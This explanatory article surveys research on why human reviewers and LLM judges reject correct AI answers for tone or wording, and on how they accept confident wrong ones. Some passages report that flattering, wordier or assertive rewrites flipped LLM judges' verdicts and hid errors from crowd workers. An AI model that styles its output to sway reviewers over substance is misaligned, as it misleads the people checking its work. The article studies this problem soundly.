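# Preference and correctness in reviews of AI answers: why accurate answers are rejected for tone or phrasing

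## What reviewers decide, and when an objection to wording is an objection to substance

People review AI answers to produce training data, to evaluate a system, or to check a draft before it goes out under somebody's name. The reviewer may be a paid annotator, a subject expert or the professional who has to sign the draft, and usually makes two judgements. An accuracy judgement is about whether the answer is true and addresses the question. A style judgement is about tone, length, format or word choice, with the content held fixed. Many review forms record only one verdict, so a correct answer can fail because the reviewer disliked its phrasing, and nobody can later tell that failure from a factual error.

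Suppose a shop lets customers return goods within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks how long she has to send back a pair of shoes, and an AI system drafts the reply "You have 30 days from delivery." The employee who approves replies rejects the draft as "too blunt", although it is correct and answers her question.

### Where people review AI answers

Developers use paid annotation to train their models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 comparisons between pairs of AI answers from over 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair, with web search to check facts, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of the explanations, words about clarity and structure in 49.5%, and words about length in 31.2%. A keyword count misses a lot, but the annotators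 were clearly weighing content and presentation in the same choice.

Developers also ask experts to judge a model's work before they release the model or make claims about it. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders often weighed structure, style and format as well as correctness, and this affected the results. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which stood out for appearance (document formatting, slide layout), came first overall.

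A reviewer who signs off on professional work is responsible for the result and can usually change it. Many clinicians now use an "ambient scribe", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the clinician corrects and signs. The shop employee does the same job with less at stake.

### Four forms of verdict

The simplest form of review is to accept or reject an answer, often with a thumbs up or down. This is quick, but for the shoe reply it records only "reject", with no reason. It may also miss the worst answers. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but some who wanted to report a harmful answer or a technical fault looked for another way to do it, especially if they saw the thumbs as only a vote.

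A numerical rating also shows how good a reviewer thinks an answer is. The employee might give the shoe reply 4 out of 7, but the score doesn't show why it lost three points. Two reviewers may also mean different things by a 4. In the same user study, the scope of a five-star scale seemed unclear, and one participant complained of "too many shades of gray".

In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two answers and picks the better one. If the employee compares the shoe reply with "Thanks for getting in touch! You have 30 days from delivery", they pick the friendlier version. The choice is easy, but the record doesn't show that both answers were right, and two wrong answers would also have produced a winner. Some forms reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues offered three strengths of preference in each direction and a "neither response is valid" option. But their guidelines used "much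 better" both when one answer was correct and the other had a major mistake, and when the two had major differences in readability and formatting.

Asking people to choose a favourite also magnifies small differences in ratings. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, had crowd workers both rate and choose among the same answers to 300 questions from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT had written two of the four answers to each question, one formal and one casual. The formal answers averaged 2.46 for overall acceptability on a scale from 0 to 3, and the casual ones averaged 2.36, but workers chose the formal answer as their favourite 47.1% of the time and the casual one 35.9%.

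The effect is starker with an LLM judge, a language model that stands in for a human reviewer. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges pairs of answers that followed instructions equally well but differed in style. When the judges compared the two answers directly, they called a tie in 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. When they scored each answer separately, the scores matched in 85% to 93% of cases. In a separate set of conversations, rewriting the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of verdicts from direct comparison and 9% of those from separate scores.

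Ratings may not be safer than pairwise choices when the judges are people. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both from human annotators and found that the two disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This figure counts a tie on one form and a choice on the other as a disagreement, and the mismatches fell mostly on answers that annotators saw as close in quality. But in some mismatches, people rated the denser answer higher and then chose the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side, which is the reverse of what the LLM judges did. The answers came from a small 2023 model, so the result is weak evidence of how people compare two good current answers.

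An edit records the most because it preserves the exact change, but it doesn't record the reason. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 consultations in which clinicians had edited notes from a commercial scribe. They sorted the edits by whether they changed clinical content, whether the model's inputs supported the change, and whether the change reflected a personal habit. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit with no support in those inputs. The estimate is rough, since an automatic tagger flagged 57% of notes and one author who checked 20 of them judged 80% of the flags correct. An unsupported edit can look like a correction. For example, a clinician may have added a test result that arrived after the visit, and the record would look the same as if the clinician had fixed a mistake, even though the result was not available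 to the model.

Whatever the form of the review, the verdict on an answer with mixed merits depends on which quality the reviewer notices most. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a critique of training on human feedback, describes annotators who judge this way and who must give a verdict even when they haven't reached one. To avoid forced verdicts, it proposes letting annotators answer "unsure" without penalty.

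### Correct or incorrect, accepted or rejected

Crossing the truth about an answer with the reviewer's decision gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **Answer is incorrect** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A false rejection is the rejection of a correct answer, and a false acceptance is the acceptance of a wrong one. "False" refers only to the answer's accuracy and doesn't imply that the reviewer was at fault. If the employee rejects the shoe reply because they mistakenly believe the limit is 14 days, that is a false rejection. If the employee rejects the draft because it lacks a greeting the shop requires, that is also a false rejection, because the answer is correct, even though the employee had a good reason.

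Preference-driven rejection means rejecting a correct and adequate answer because the reviewer would have worded it differently. A true answer is still inadequate if its reader cannot understand it or if it breaks a rule the reviewer has a duty to enforce.

Rejection rates are easy to misread because the more accurate the answers are, the larger the share of rejections that fall on correct ones. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 replies, 90 of them correct, and an employee rejects 18 of the correct replies and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The false rejection rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%, but 18 of the 26 rejections, or 69%, were of correct answers. A manager who reads the 74% acceptance rate as an accuracy score will underestimate the system's accuracy, which is 90%.

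Pairwise comparisons do not fit the table without extra information. A reviewer who prefers the friendlier of two correct replies has not rejected either one in the ordinary sense. Preferring the friendlier reply is an error of accuracy only if that reply was wrong and the other was right. Edits also need a threshold for how much rewriting counts as a rejection.

### Where wording becomes substance

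Small changes to the shoe reply show why "the reviewer objected to the wording" settles very little.

Suppose the employee wants the reply to say "From delivery, you have 30 days." The customer learns the same thing from either sentence, so the objection is a matter of taste. If the draft lacks a greeting that house style requires, she still learns the deadline, but the employee is applying the shop's written rule. Translators have long worked this way. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, part of a widely used framework for grading translations, defines an error as a breach of a rule of good writing or translation "according to specifications", and the framework lists accuracy and style as separate dimensions of quality.

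If the draft instead says "You usually have about 30 days", an employee who calls it vague is objecting to substance, because the wording changes the meaning. A customer on day 32 could reasonably post the shoes and then find that the shop refuses them. An employee may also introduce this error into a correct answer by softening "You have 30 days" to "usually about 30 days" because the original seems too blunt.

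Or the draft reads "The rescission window lapses 30 days post-fulfilment." That is true, but useless to a customer who can't tell from it when she has to send her shoes back. Finally, suppose she bought the shoes in a sale, and sale goods have a 14-day limit. "You have 30 days from delivery" then states the general rule correctly but is the wrong answer for her, because it omits the exception.

A workable test is to ask whether the reviewer's wording would change what the intended reader believes or does, and whether the current wording breaks a written standard. If neither is true, the objection is one of taste, and rejecting the answer because of it is preference-driven.

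Law and accounting have used standards similar to the first part for decades. The FTC (1983), the US consumer-protection agency, treats a misleading claim or omission as material if it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision. The IFRS Foundation, which publishes international accounting standards, treats information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring" it could reasonably influence the decisions of those who read the accounts. "Obscuring" covers the jargon case. The article on *Misleading omissions* in European Union consumer law covers it too, because it treats material information as omitted if a trader gives it in an unclear or unintelligible way. These rules govern sellers and companies, so they are only analogies for the review of AI answers.

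To apply the test, the reviewer has to name a specific effect the wording would have on the reader. Otherwise almost any objection could pass, because almost any wording might affect somebody, and an employee who finds an answer "too blunt" can always say that customers will be put off. "Customers who get curt replies phone the helpline to check" is a claim about behaviour that the shop can compare with its call records, whereas "I wouldn't say it like that" names no effect. The reader here is a reasonable member of the intended audience, as in the FTC's rule, and not the reviewer. A yes shows that the dispute is about substance, but the reviewer may still be wrong, as with the softened "usually about 30 days".

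### Hard cases

The message "You have lung cancer and it has spread to your liver" is fine between two oncologists. A patient who opens it alone might decide that treatment is pointless and skip the next appointment, in which case the objection to its bluntness is about what the reader will do. The FTC singles out terminally ill people as an audience whose likely reaction needs to be judged separately, though its concern is exaggerated promises of a cure. The gentler "We found some changes we'd like to discuss" carries a similar risk, because it may leave the patient believing that nothing serious has happened.

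The test handles one version of this case badly. Suppose the patient understands the blunt message and keeps the appointment, but is hurt by the way she was told. The wording hasn't changed anything she believes or does, so under the first part of the test the objection is only a matter of taste, which seems wrong. It counts as an objection to substance only under the second part, and only if the hospital has a written standard for breaking bad news, which is a good reason for hospitals to write one.

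Hedges often affect the substance of an answer, even though they look like style. "This may be pneumonia" and "This is pneumonia" can lead to different prescriptions. Jeong and colleagues therefore class a change in the amount of certainty as a clinical edit, as they do corrections of fact, but they add that such changes can also reflect a clinician's personal practice. A draft that hedges when the evidence is firm misstates the evidence. But if two clinicians would read "suggestive of" and "consistent with" the same way and treat the patient the same way, swapping one for the other is habit.

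Even an objection to word order can be an objection to substance. Moving a clause in the shoe reply changed nothing, but a reply that opens with "30 days" and doesn't mention the 14-day limit for sale goods until its fourth paragraph will mislead anyone who stops reading before then. The FTC similarly holds that accurate text lower down in an advertisement may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

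Wang and colleagues' guidelines treat format similarly. A bulleted list where the user asked for a table counts against correctness because it fails to follow instructions, while minor formatting differences justify only a "slightly better" rating.

### The case that style is part of quality

Some people would argue against separating wording from substance, because a reviewer who has to send an answer is right to judge it as a whole, as the recipient will. Stewart, Gonçalves and colleagues make a version of this case for translation in *Business Critical Errors*, arguing that quality depends on use and that a customer may care about register and brand consistency that a general-purpose translation does not provide. The GDPval results also support it. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and over half of the PDFs it generated contained black squares. An accountant could not send such a file to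 a client, even if the figures were correct. In fiction, style is most of the task. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, filters for objective correctness first so that reviewers judge only taste.

Most of this argument is right, and the test already allows for most of it. Black squares stop a reader from reading, and a brand's tone of voice can go into a style guide. The argument justifies asking reviewers about style and rejecting an answer whose style fails its purpose.

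One reviewer's dislike of a phrasing does not establish that the reader would dislike it. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), annotators agreed more about which text answered a prompt better than about which one matched a given author's style, even though they had a sample of that author's writing. An employee who rejects the shoe reply has even less information to judge by.

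Accuracy still mattered more than style when Kamoda and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings to calculate how much each quality contributed to an answer's overall acceptability. Going from fully accurate to fully inaccurate lowered acceptability by about 2.05 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Having far too little or too much information lowered it by 0.74, and being clearly too casual or too formal lowered it by 0.34. The formality rating covered only vocabulary, grammar and spelling. The answers also varied widely in accuracy, since half were written by ChatGPT in May 2023 and half were older answers by Reddit users, which scored lower for factuality on average. When two answers are both correct, accuracy doesn't separate them, so a small preference about tone can decide which one a reviewer prefers.

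Above all, the argument does not justify recording a complaint about style as a finding of inaccuracy. Reviewers can judge style and accuracy separately. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers compared pairs of AI-made documents without knowing which model had made them, and chose separate winners for formatting, accuracy and overall quality. Translation graders also weight each error by severity. *Measuring content quality with error typology*, a guide from the translation-industry body TAUS, cites weights of 1 for a minor issue, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one, and infers a weight of 0 for anything merely preferential. On that scale, the shoe reply loses about one point for the missing greeting, ten or more for the omitted sale exception, and none for being "too blunt" if the reviewer gives no further reason.

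## Explanations from psychology and measurement theory

An employee who rejects "You have 30 days from delivery" as too blunt may know that it is right, or the bluntness may have made them doubt it. If the review form had a separate accuracy rating, the employee would mark the reply as accurate in the first case but not in the second.

Doubt of this sort may come from the halo effect, processing fluency, or substitution, which means answering an easier question than the one on the form. Three other explanations apply even when the reviewer doesn't believe the answer is wrong. The reviewer may compare it with the answer they would have written, construct a preference because the form requires one, or have to sign the text and so be accountable for it. Researchers have tested constructed preferences on reviews of AI answers, and have tested the halo effect and substitution less directly. Support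 for the other three explanations comes mostly from studies of trivia statements (fluency), management experiments (comparison with an imagined answer), and argument (accountability).

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). In a 1915 study of two industrial corporations, estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were highly correlated, and the correlations were suspiciously similar. Thorndike concluded that the raters thought of each man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling colour their other judgements of him. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at .58 with leadership and .64 with character, but also at .51 with physique,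 and it is hard to see why more intelligent cadets would have had much better physiques.

Correlations between ratings can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities sometimes do go together. A well-phrased AI answer may really be more accurate on average. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) therefore kept the person being rated the same and changed only his manner. They showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with a Belgian college instructor, who was either warm and respectful or cold and distrustful. Students who saw the warm version liked him more (5.48 against 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but hardly anyone in the cold group did.

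The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings barely differed. Because a silent video can't show whether his accent changed, the results for appearance and mannerisms are firmer than the result for accent.

Most of the students denied that liking or disliking him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold interview tended to believe instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. A reviewer in the same position would give a sincere but mistaken reason for rejecting an answer, so "I rejected it because it's inaccurate" is weak evidence of what caused the rejection.

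Reviews of AI answers show signs of a halo effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowd workers marked off-topic answers as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds and found that participants often confused correctness with relevance, bias and consistency.

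But people can rate different qualities somewhat independently. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), human scores for the coherence and consistency of the same texts correlated at 0.315, well below the figures for Thorndike's judge. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.979 when it rated several qualities together. For this reason, some developers now have LLM judges score one criterion at a time, as in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which cites Thorndike.

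If there is a halo effect, a grating tone should lower reviewers' ratings of qualities unrelated to tone, even those they can easily check. A clear example would be an employee who has the returns policy open and still marks down a correct but blunt reply for accuracy.

### Processing fluency

People may also take the ease of reading a statement as a sign that it is true. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of them about obscure cities. Some statements were in colours that stood out against a white screen and others were in paler colours. The students judged the paler statements true at about chance level, and the more visible ones true more often. The effect was small, but a statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true.

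The finding that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it is shown in high colour contrast has not held up well. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online experiments modelled on a previous study of colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but they did not judge them true more often. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

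Colour is also very different from phrasing. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) reports a closer test, in which people saw obscure facts in either concrete or abstract wording. For example, the concrete "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" became the abstract "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River". An earlier experiment with 46 people had found that concrete wording made statements seem truer by 0.48 standard deviations. Henderson and colleagues repeated it with about five times as many people, once on paper and once online, and found effects of 0.08 and 0.11. Neither result was clearly different from zero. Concreteness isn't the same as ease of reading, but the experiments match the situation of a reviewer with two phrasings of one fact, and the phrasing made almost no difference.

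Even a robust fluency effect could at most explain why a reviewer distrusts a correct answer written in dense or technical prose. It would not explain why the employee rejects "You have 30 days from delivery." That sentence is very easy to read, so fluency predicts that the employee will believe it.

The evidence is ambiguous about whether fluency makes AI answers seem more accurate. Hosking and colleagues had models write some answers in simple language and others in complex language. Crowd workers reported factual errors at about the same rate in both, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the complex ones. The workers therefore overrated the accuracy of the simple answers relative to the complex ones. Fluency could explain this, but so could workers hardly checking the facts.

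An experimenter could separate the fluency explanation from the halo effect by shortening the sentences of a rude answer while leaving it just as rude. If the fluency explanation is right, reviewers should then trust the answer more, at least on facts they don't already know.

### Answering an easier question

A reviewer sees the tone of an answer at once but has to work to check its facts. When asked "Is this correct?", they may instead answer "Does this sound right?" without noticing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick named this attribute substitution in 2002. It differs from the halo effect because it depends on effort, so a reviewer who can see the facts as easily as the tone doesn't need the shortcut.

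Hosking and colleagues suspected that annotators take such shortcuts, and their results were consistent with this. They asked one group of crowd workers to mark specific errors in AI answers and another group to rate the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. The first group's agreement, on a statistic where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for whether the model had refused to answer, which is easy to see, and 0.64 for factual errors, which take work to find. Refusals lowered the overall ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

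However, the raters may have thought a refusal was worse than a mistake. And the crowd workers in Kamoda and colleagues' study, described earlier, gave accuracy far more weight than anything else. The two results are compatible because Kamoda and colleagues compared fully accurate answers with fully inaccurate ones, whereas in Hosking and colleagues' study even a single error counted. Reviewers may mark down an answer that is wrong throughout but overlook a single wrong date.

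Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers. Substitution predicts this, but the researchers changed both the tasks and the rating form from round to round, so the form may have contributed.

Both studies are better evidence that reviewers accept wrong answers than that they reject correct ones. The same shortcut should lead reviewers to reject correct answers when the tone is off-putting, but only where the facts are hard to check. It therefore doesn't explain the shoe reply well, since the employee probably knows the returns policy by heart. It better explains a rejection by a reviewer who has two minutes to judge an answer about inheritance tax. If the shortcut is the cause, showing that reviewer the relevant tax rule next to the answer should stop a dislike of its tone from affecting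 the accuracy rating. If the dislike still lowers the rating, a halo effect is more likely the cause.

### The answer the reviewer would have written

Reviewers who know a subject often have their own answer in mind before they finish reading the AI's, and any difference can then feel like a mistake. An employee who would have written "Hi Anna, you've got 30 days from delivery, so there's plenty of time!" may see the plain reply as their own with the greeting and reassurance missing.

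The experimental support is indirect. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1997) describes an experiment in which the management researcher Jeffrey Pfeffer, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and two doctoral students had 282 MBA students supervise the design of a wristwatch advertisement. The more control the students felt they had over the work, the better they thought the final advertisement was. Someone who receives a finished AI draft has had no control over it, so this effect would not raise their opinion of it.

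In two experiments reported in *Blind in one eye* (Baer and Brown, 2012), people who felt that an idea was theirs welcomed suggestions that added to it and shunned those that took something away. By analogy, a reviewer with a full answer in mind might object more to a terse draft than to a wordy one. The analogy is loose, though, because a reviewer does not own the AI's draft.

Neither experiment asked people to judge a text against one they would have written themselves. Translators who rewrite correct machine translations provide more direct evidence, though it comes from the field. People's expectations of a system also affect how they judge it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in 162 users' impressions of a model depended on whether it had met their expectations, not on how well the users had done the task.

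This explanation predicts that reviewers' own writing habits will determine which correct answers they reject. Suppose a shop asks its employees to write a reply to Anna before they see the AI's. They would probably approve the blunt draft if their own reply was curt and reject it if theirs was chatty. Writing first might also increase the number of rejections, since it turns a vague idea of the answer into specific wording. The shop would need to record accuracy judgements too, because writing a reply also makes people look up the policy.

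### Preferences that the form creates

Sometimes a reviewer has no preference until asked for one. Psychologists have known since the early 1970s that people may choose option A over option B and then give B the higher rating, as some of Bansal and colleagues' annotators did with AI answers. This reversal makes much more sense if people work out a preference each time from whatever the question brings to mind than if they report one they already had.

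Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on reviewers' choices, assumes that a reviewer has a preference about an answer, that the review form captures it, and that pooling many reviewers' responses gives the right verdict when they disagree. Most of the debate has been about pooling. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this debate is premature because some of the responses may not be preferences at all. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart.

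They sort responses by how much each one reveals about the reviewer's values. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. In each row, one person scored the same reply on different occasions.

| Type of response | Signal | Example | Scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | None | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
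| Constructed preference: made up on the spot | Weak | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: a confused or careless response | None | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen the reviewers |
| Genuine preference, though perhaps unsettled | Strongest | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63, 85 | Use for training |

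Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt, reply and model were identical in 44 of those 136 pairs, of which the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

One of the 25 was an accurate and helpful reply to "Can you bury a geocache?" (a container hidden for others to find by GPS). The same person scored it 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. With a pass mark of 50, it would have passed or failed depending on when they reviewed it.

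The label "non-attitude" is less certain than the scores. It depends on the researchers' opinion that nobody could have a real preference about such a reply, yet they concede that someone might want more or less detail about geocaching. They also chose the 44 cases because their scores differed, so the breakdown doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among reviews in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B three times out of four has a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably train on. But unstable judgements may not average out, because they may be skewed in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, less consistent reviewers gave lower harm ratings, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. These ratings don't show whether unstable reviewers also tend to reject correct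 answers.

Consistency checks also miss people who misread the question the same way every time, such as an employee who marks every blunt reply "inaccurate".

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested constructed preferences by secretly swapping people's choices. Earlier researchers had done this with photographs of faces and found that people noticed only 13% of the swaps and explained choices they had never made. Wu asked 50 online annotators to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. The annotators noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One annotator had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

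This result doesn't prove that the annotators had no preference when they chose. They couldn't see the two answers side by side on the second page, so some may have forgotten which unfamiliar text was which. Some of their justifications matched the answer they had originally picked. The answers in each pair may also have been similar in quality, since the annotators' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. The result therefore applies best to close choices, such as between two correct answers that differ in tone.

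If reviewers construct their preferences while reviewing, the same person should reject a blunt reply one week and approve it the next, and many objections to style should disappear once the form includes a "no preference" option. Reviewers who instead compare each draft with the reply they would have written should be much more consistent, for example by objecting every time a draft lacks the greeting they would have used.

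### Accountability for the text

A person who signs a text has reasons to care about its wording that a paid annotator lacks. For example, a family doctor whose patients have been reading her letters for ten years may reject a correct AI draft because it sounds nothing like her. A patient who noticed the change might reasonably wonder whether she had looked at the test results herself. If the patient complains, the doctor has to answer for the letter, while an annotator would never hear about it.

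Unlike the halo effect, this can be a good reason to reject a draft if she has grounds to think her patients would react that way. Accountability should also make her check the facts more carefully and so reject more inaccurate drafts.

The annotators in the experiments by Wu and by Hosking and colleagues did not sign the answers they judged, so those results can't show how much accountability adds. A hospital could test this by having a doctor review similar draft letters, half to be sent under her own name and half under a colleague's. If accountability drives her objections to voice, she should make fewer of them to the colleague's letters. If she is comparing every draft with the letter she would have written, she should object equally often to both.

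## Experiments that vary the style or the label of an answer

An experimenter can test whether wording makes reviewers reject correct answers by changing the wording, keeping the facts the same and comparing the verdicts. Changing only the wording is hard, because a shorter answer usually contains less information and a more cautious one usually makes fewer claims. Two early experiments, from 2023, ran into this problem. They also used models that are now long out of date, so they are better evidence about how people judge answers than about how often AI systems make mistakes. Later experimenters controlled tone more tightly, or changed only the name of the answer's supposed author.

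### Length, grammar and factual errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked people to compare answers with deliberate flaws. They took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. Six kinds were about 100 words long: a correct answer, three with factual errors (one minor, several minor or several major), and two that were correct but written in a learner's English, with either spelling mistakes or faulty grammar. The other six were the same but about 50 words long. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended flaws. Some of the major errors were obvious, as in an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

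Wu and Aji compared every kind of answer with every other kind on every question, once in each left-right order, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They paid 377 crowd workers in the United States to pick the better answer or call a tie, and the workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. Their expertise was in English, not the subject matter, and each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

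Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to estimate skill. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 points. Before each comparison, the current ratings of answers A and B, written R_A and R_B, give an expected score for A:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the comparison, A's rating changes by 32 × (S_A − E_A), where S_A is A's actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss) and E_A is its expected score. If both answers are rated 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. A win over a higher-rated answer adds more points. The order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 0.64.

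| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 | 710 |
| Correct with faulty grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct with faulty grammar, short | 921 | 855 | 582 |

The crowd workers rated short correct answers (970) below long answers with several major errors (1025). Halving the length of a correct answer lowered their rating of it by 121 points, while adding major errors lowered it by only 66. The experts rated the short correct answers higher than the long ones with major errors, at 1029 to 892.

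The experts also erred on short correct answers with faulty grammar, rating them at 855, 37 points below long answers with major errors. They rated long correct answers with the same faulty grammar at 1108, so the low rating seems to have resulted from brevity and bad grammar together. But the 37-point gap could easily be chance, because the experts' rating for each kind of answer comes from only about 33 comparisons, against 880 for the crowd workers. GPT-4, as a judge, penalized bad grammar much more than the experts did. It rated even long correct answers with faulty grammar (771) below long answers with major errors (861).

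Reviewers sometimes have a good reason to prefer the longer answer. Wu and Aji point out that level of detail was one of the criteria, and 50 words about stress may help less than 100. The crowd workers' small penalty for major errors is harder to defend. It suggests that they mostly didn't check the facts, and asking them about accuracy separately barely helped. Careless clicking would explain why their ratings all stayed close to 1000, but not why they favoured long answers.

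Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning problems, one at a time rather than in pairs. Eight answers were correct, and the researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in the other seven. The participants accepted an estimated 72% of the short correct answers, 81% of the medium ones and 80% of the long ones. The lower rate for short answers fits a bias against them, but that rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 85%. Each problem also came with only one answer, so the short answers may have belonged to harder problems. People who rejected a correct answer may also have misjudged its logic, whatever they thought of the wording.

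### Cautious and assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues had five models of the time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with or without an instruction about tone. One instruction was to respond cautiously and defensively, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to respond with authority, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who never saw the instructions, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The figures below exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

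| Hidden instruction | Answers that crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones and fewer in the assertive answers, which was the opposite of what the researchers found.

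The figures don't establish that a cautious tone makes people reject correct answers. The crowd workers marked errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers, compared with the researchers' 12.5%. The rates don't show whether the workers marked the right answers, but every one they marked could have contained a real error. The tone may have made them suspicious enough to look things up, as the form told them to, which would have been an improvement. The result is much stronger evidence of false acceptance, because the workers missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

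The hidden instructions also changed the length and content of the answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They received the lowest ratings for overall quality, and some deserved low ratings regardless of their modest tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model cautiously replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin, then described how to make ordinary gin.

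Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to changing only the tone. They showed each of 800 people one explanation, in which a model reasoned step by step about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers swapped individual words to make the explanations hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious").

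Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Confident wording therefore made people less likely to report errors, as in the earlier experiment. Hedging made little difference, since the 3.4-point gap from neutral is well within the margin of error. Tone also had almost no effect on how much people agreed with the model's verdict or said they would trust it.

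These percentages appear to cover both sound and flawed explanations, because participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. So some of the errors reported in hedged explanations were probably false alarms, but the overall rates don't show how many.

Participants reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. The rate was 4% when the model's moral verdict matched the label in the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, and 27% when it didn't. People seem to have treated a conclusion they disagreed with as a sign of bad reasoning. That suspicion is less sensible here than in arithmetic, where a wrong total means a wrong step somewhere. The benchmark's labels record what most annotators thought was acceptable, and two people can reason soundly from the same picture to different moral views.

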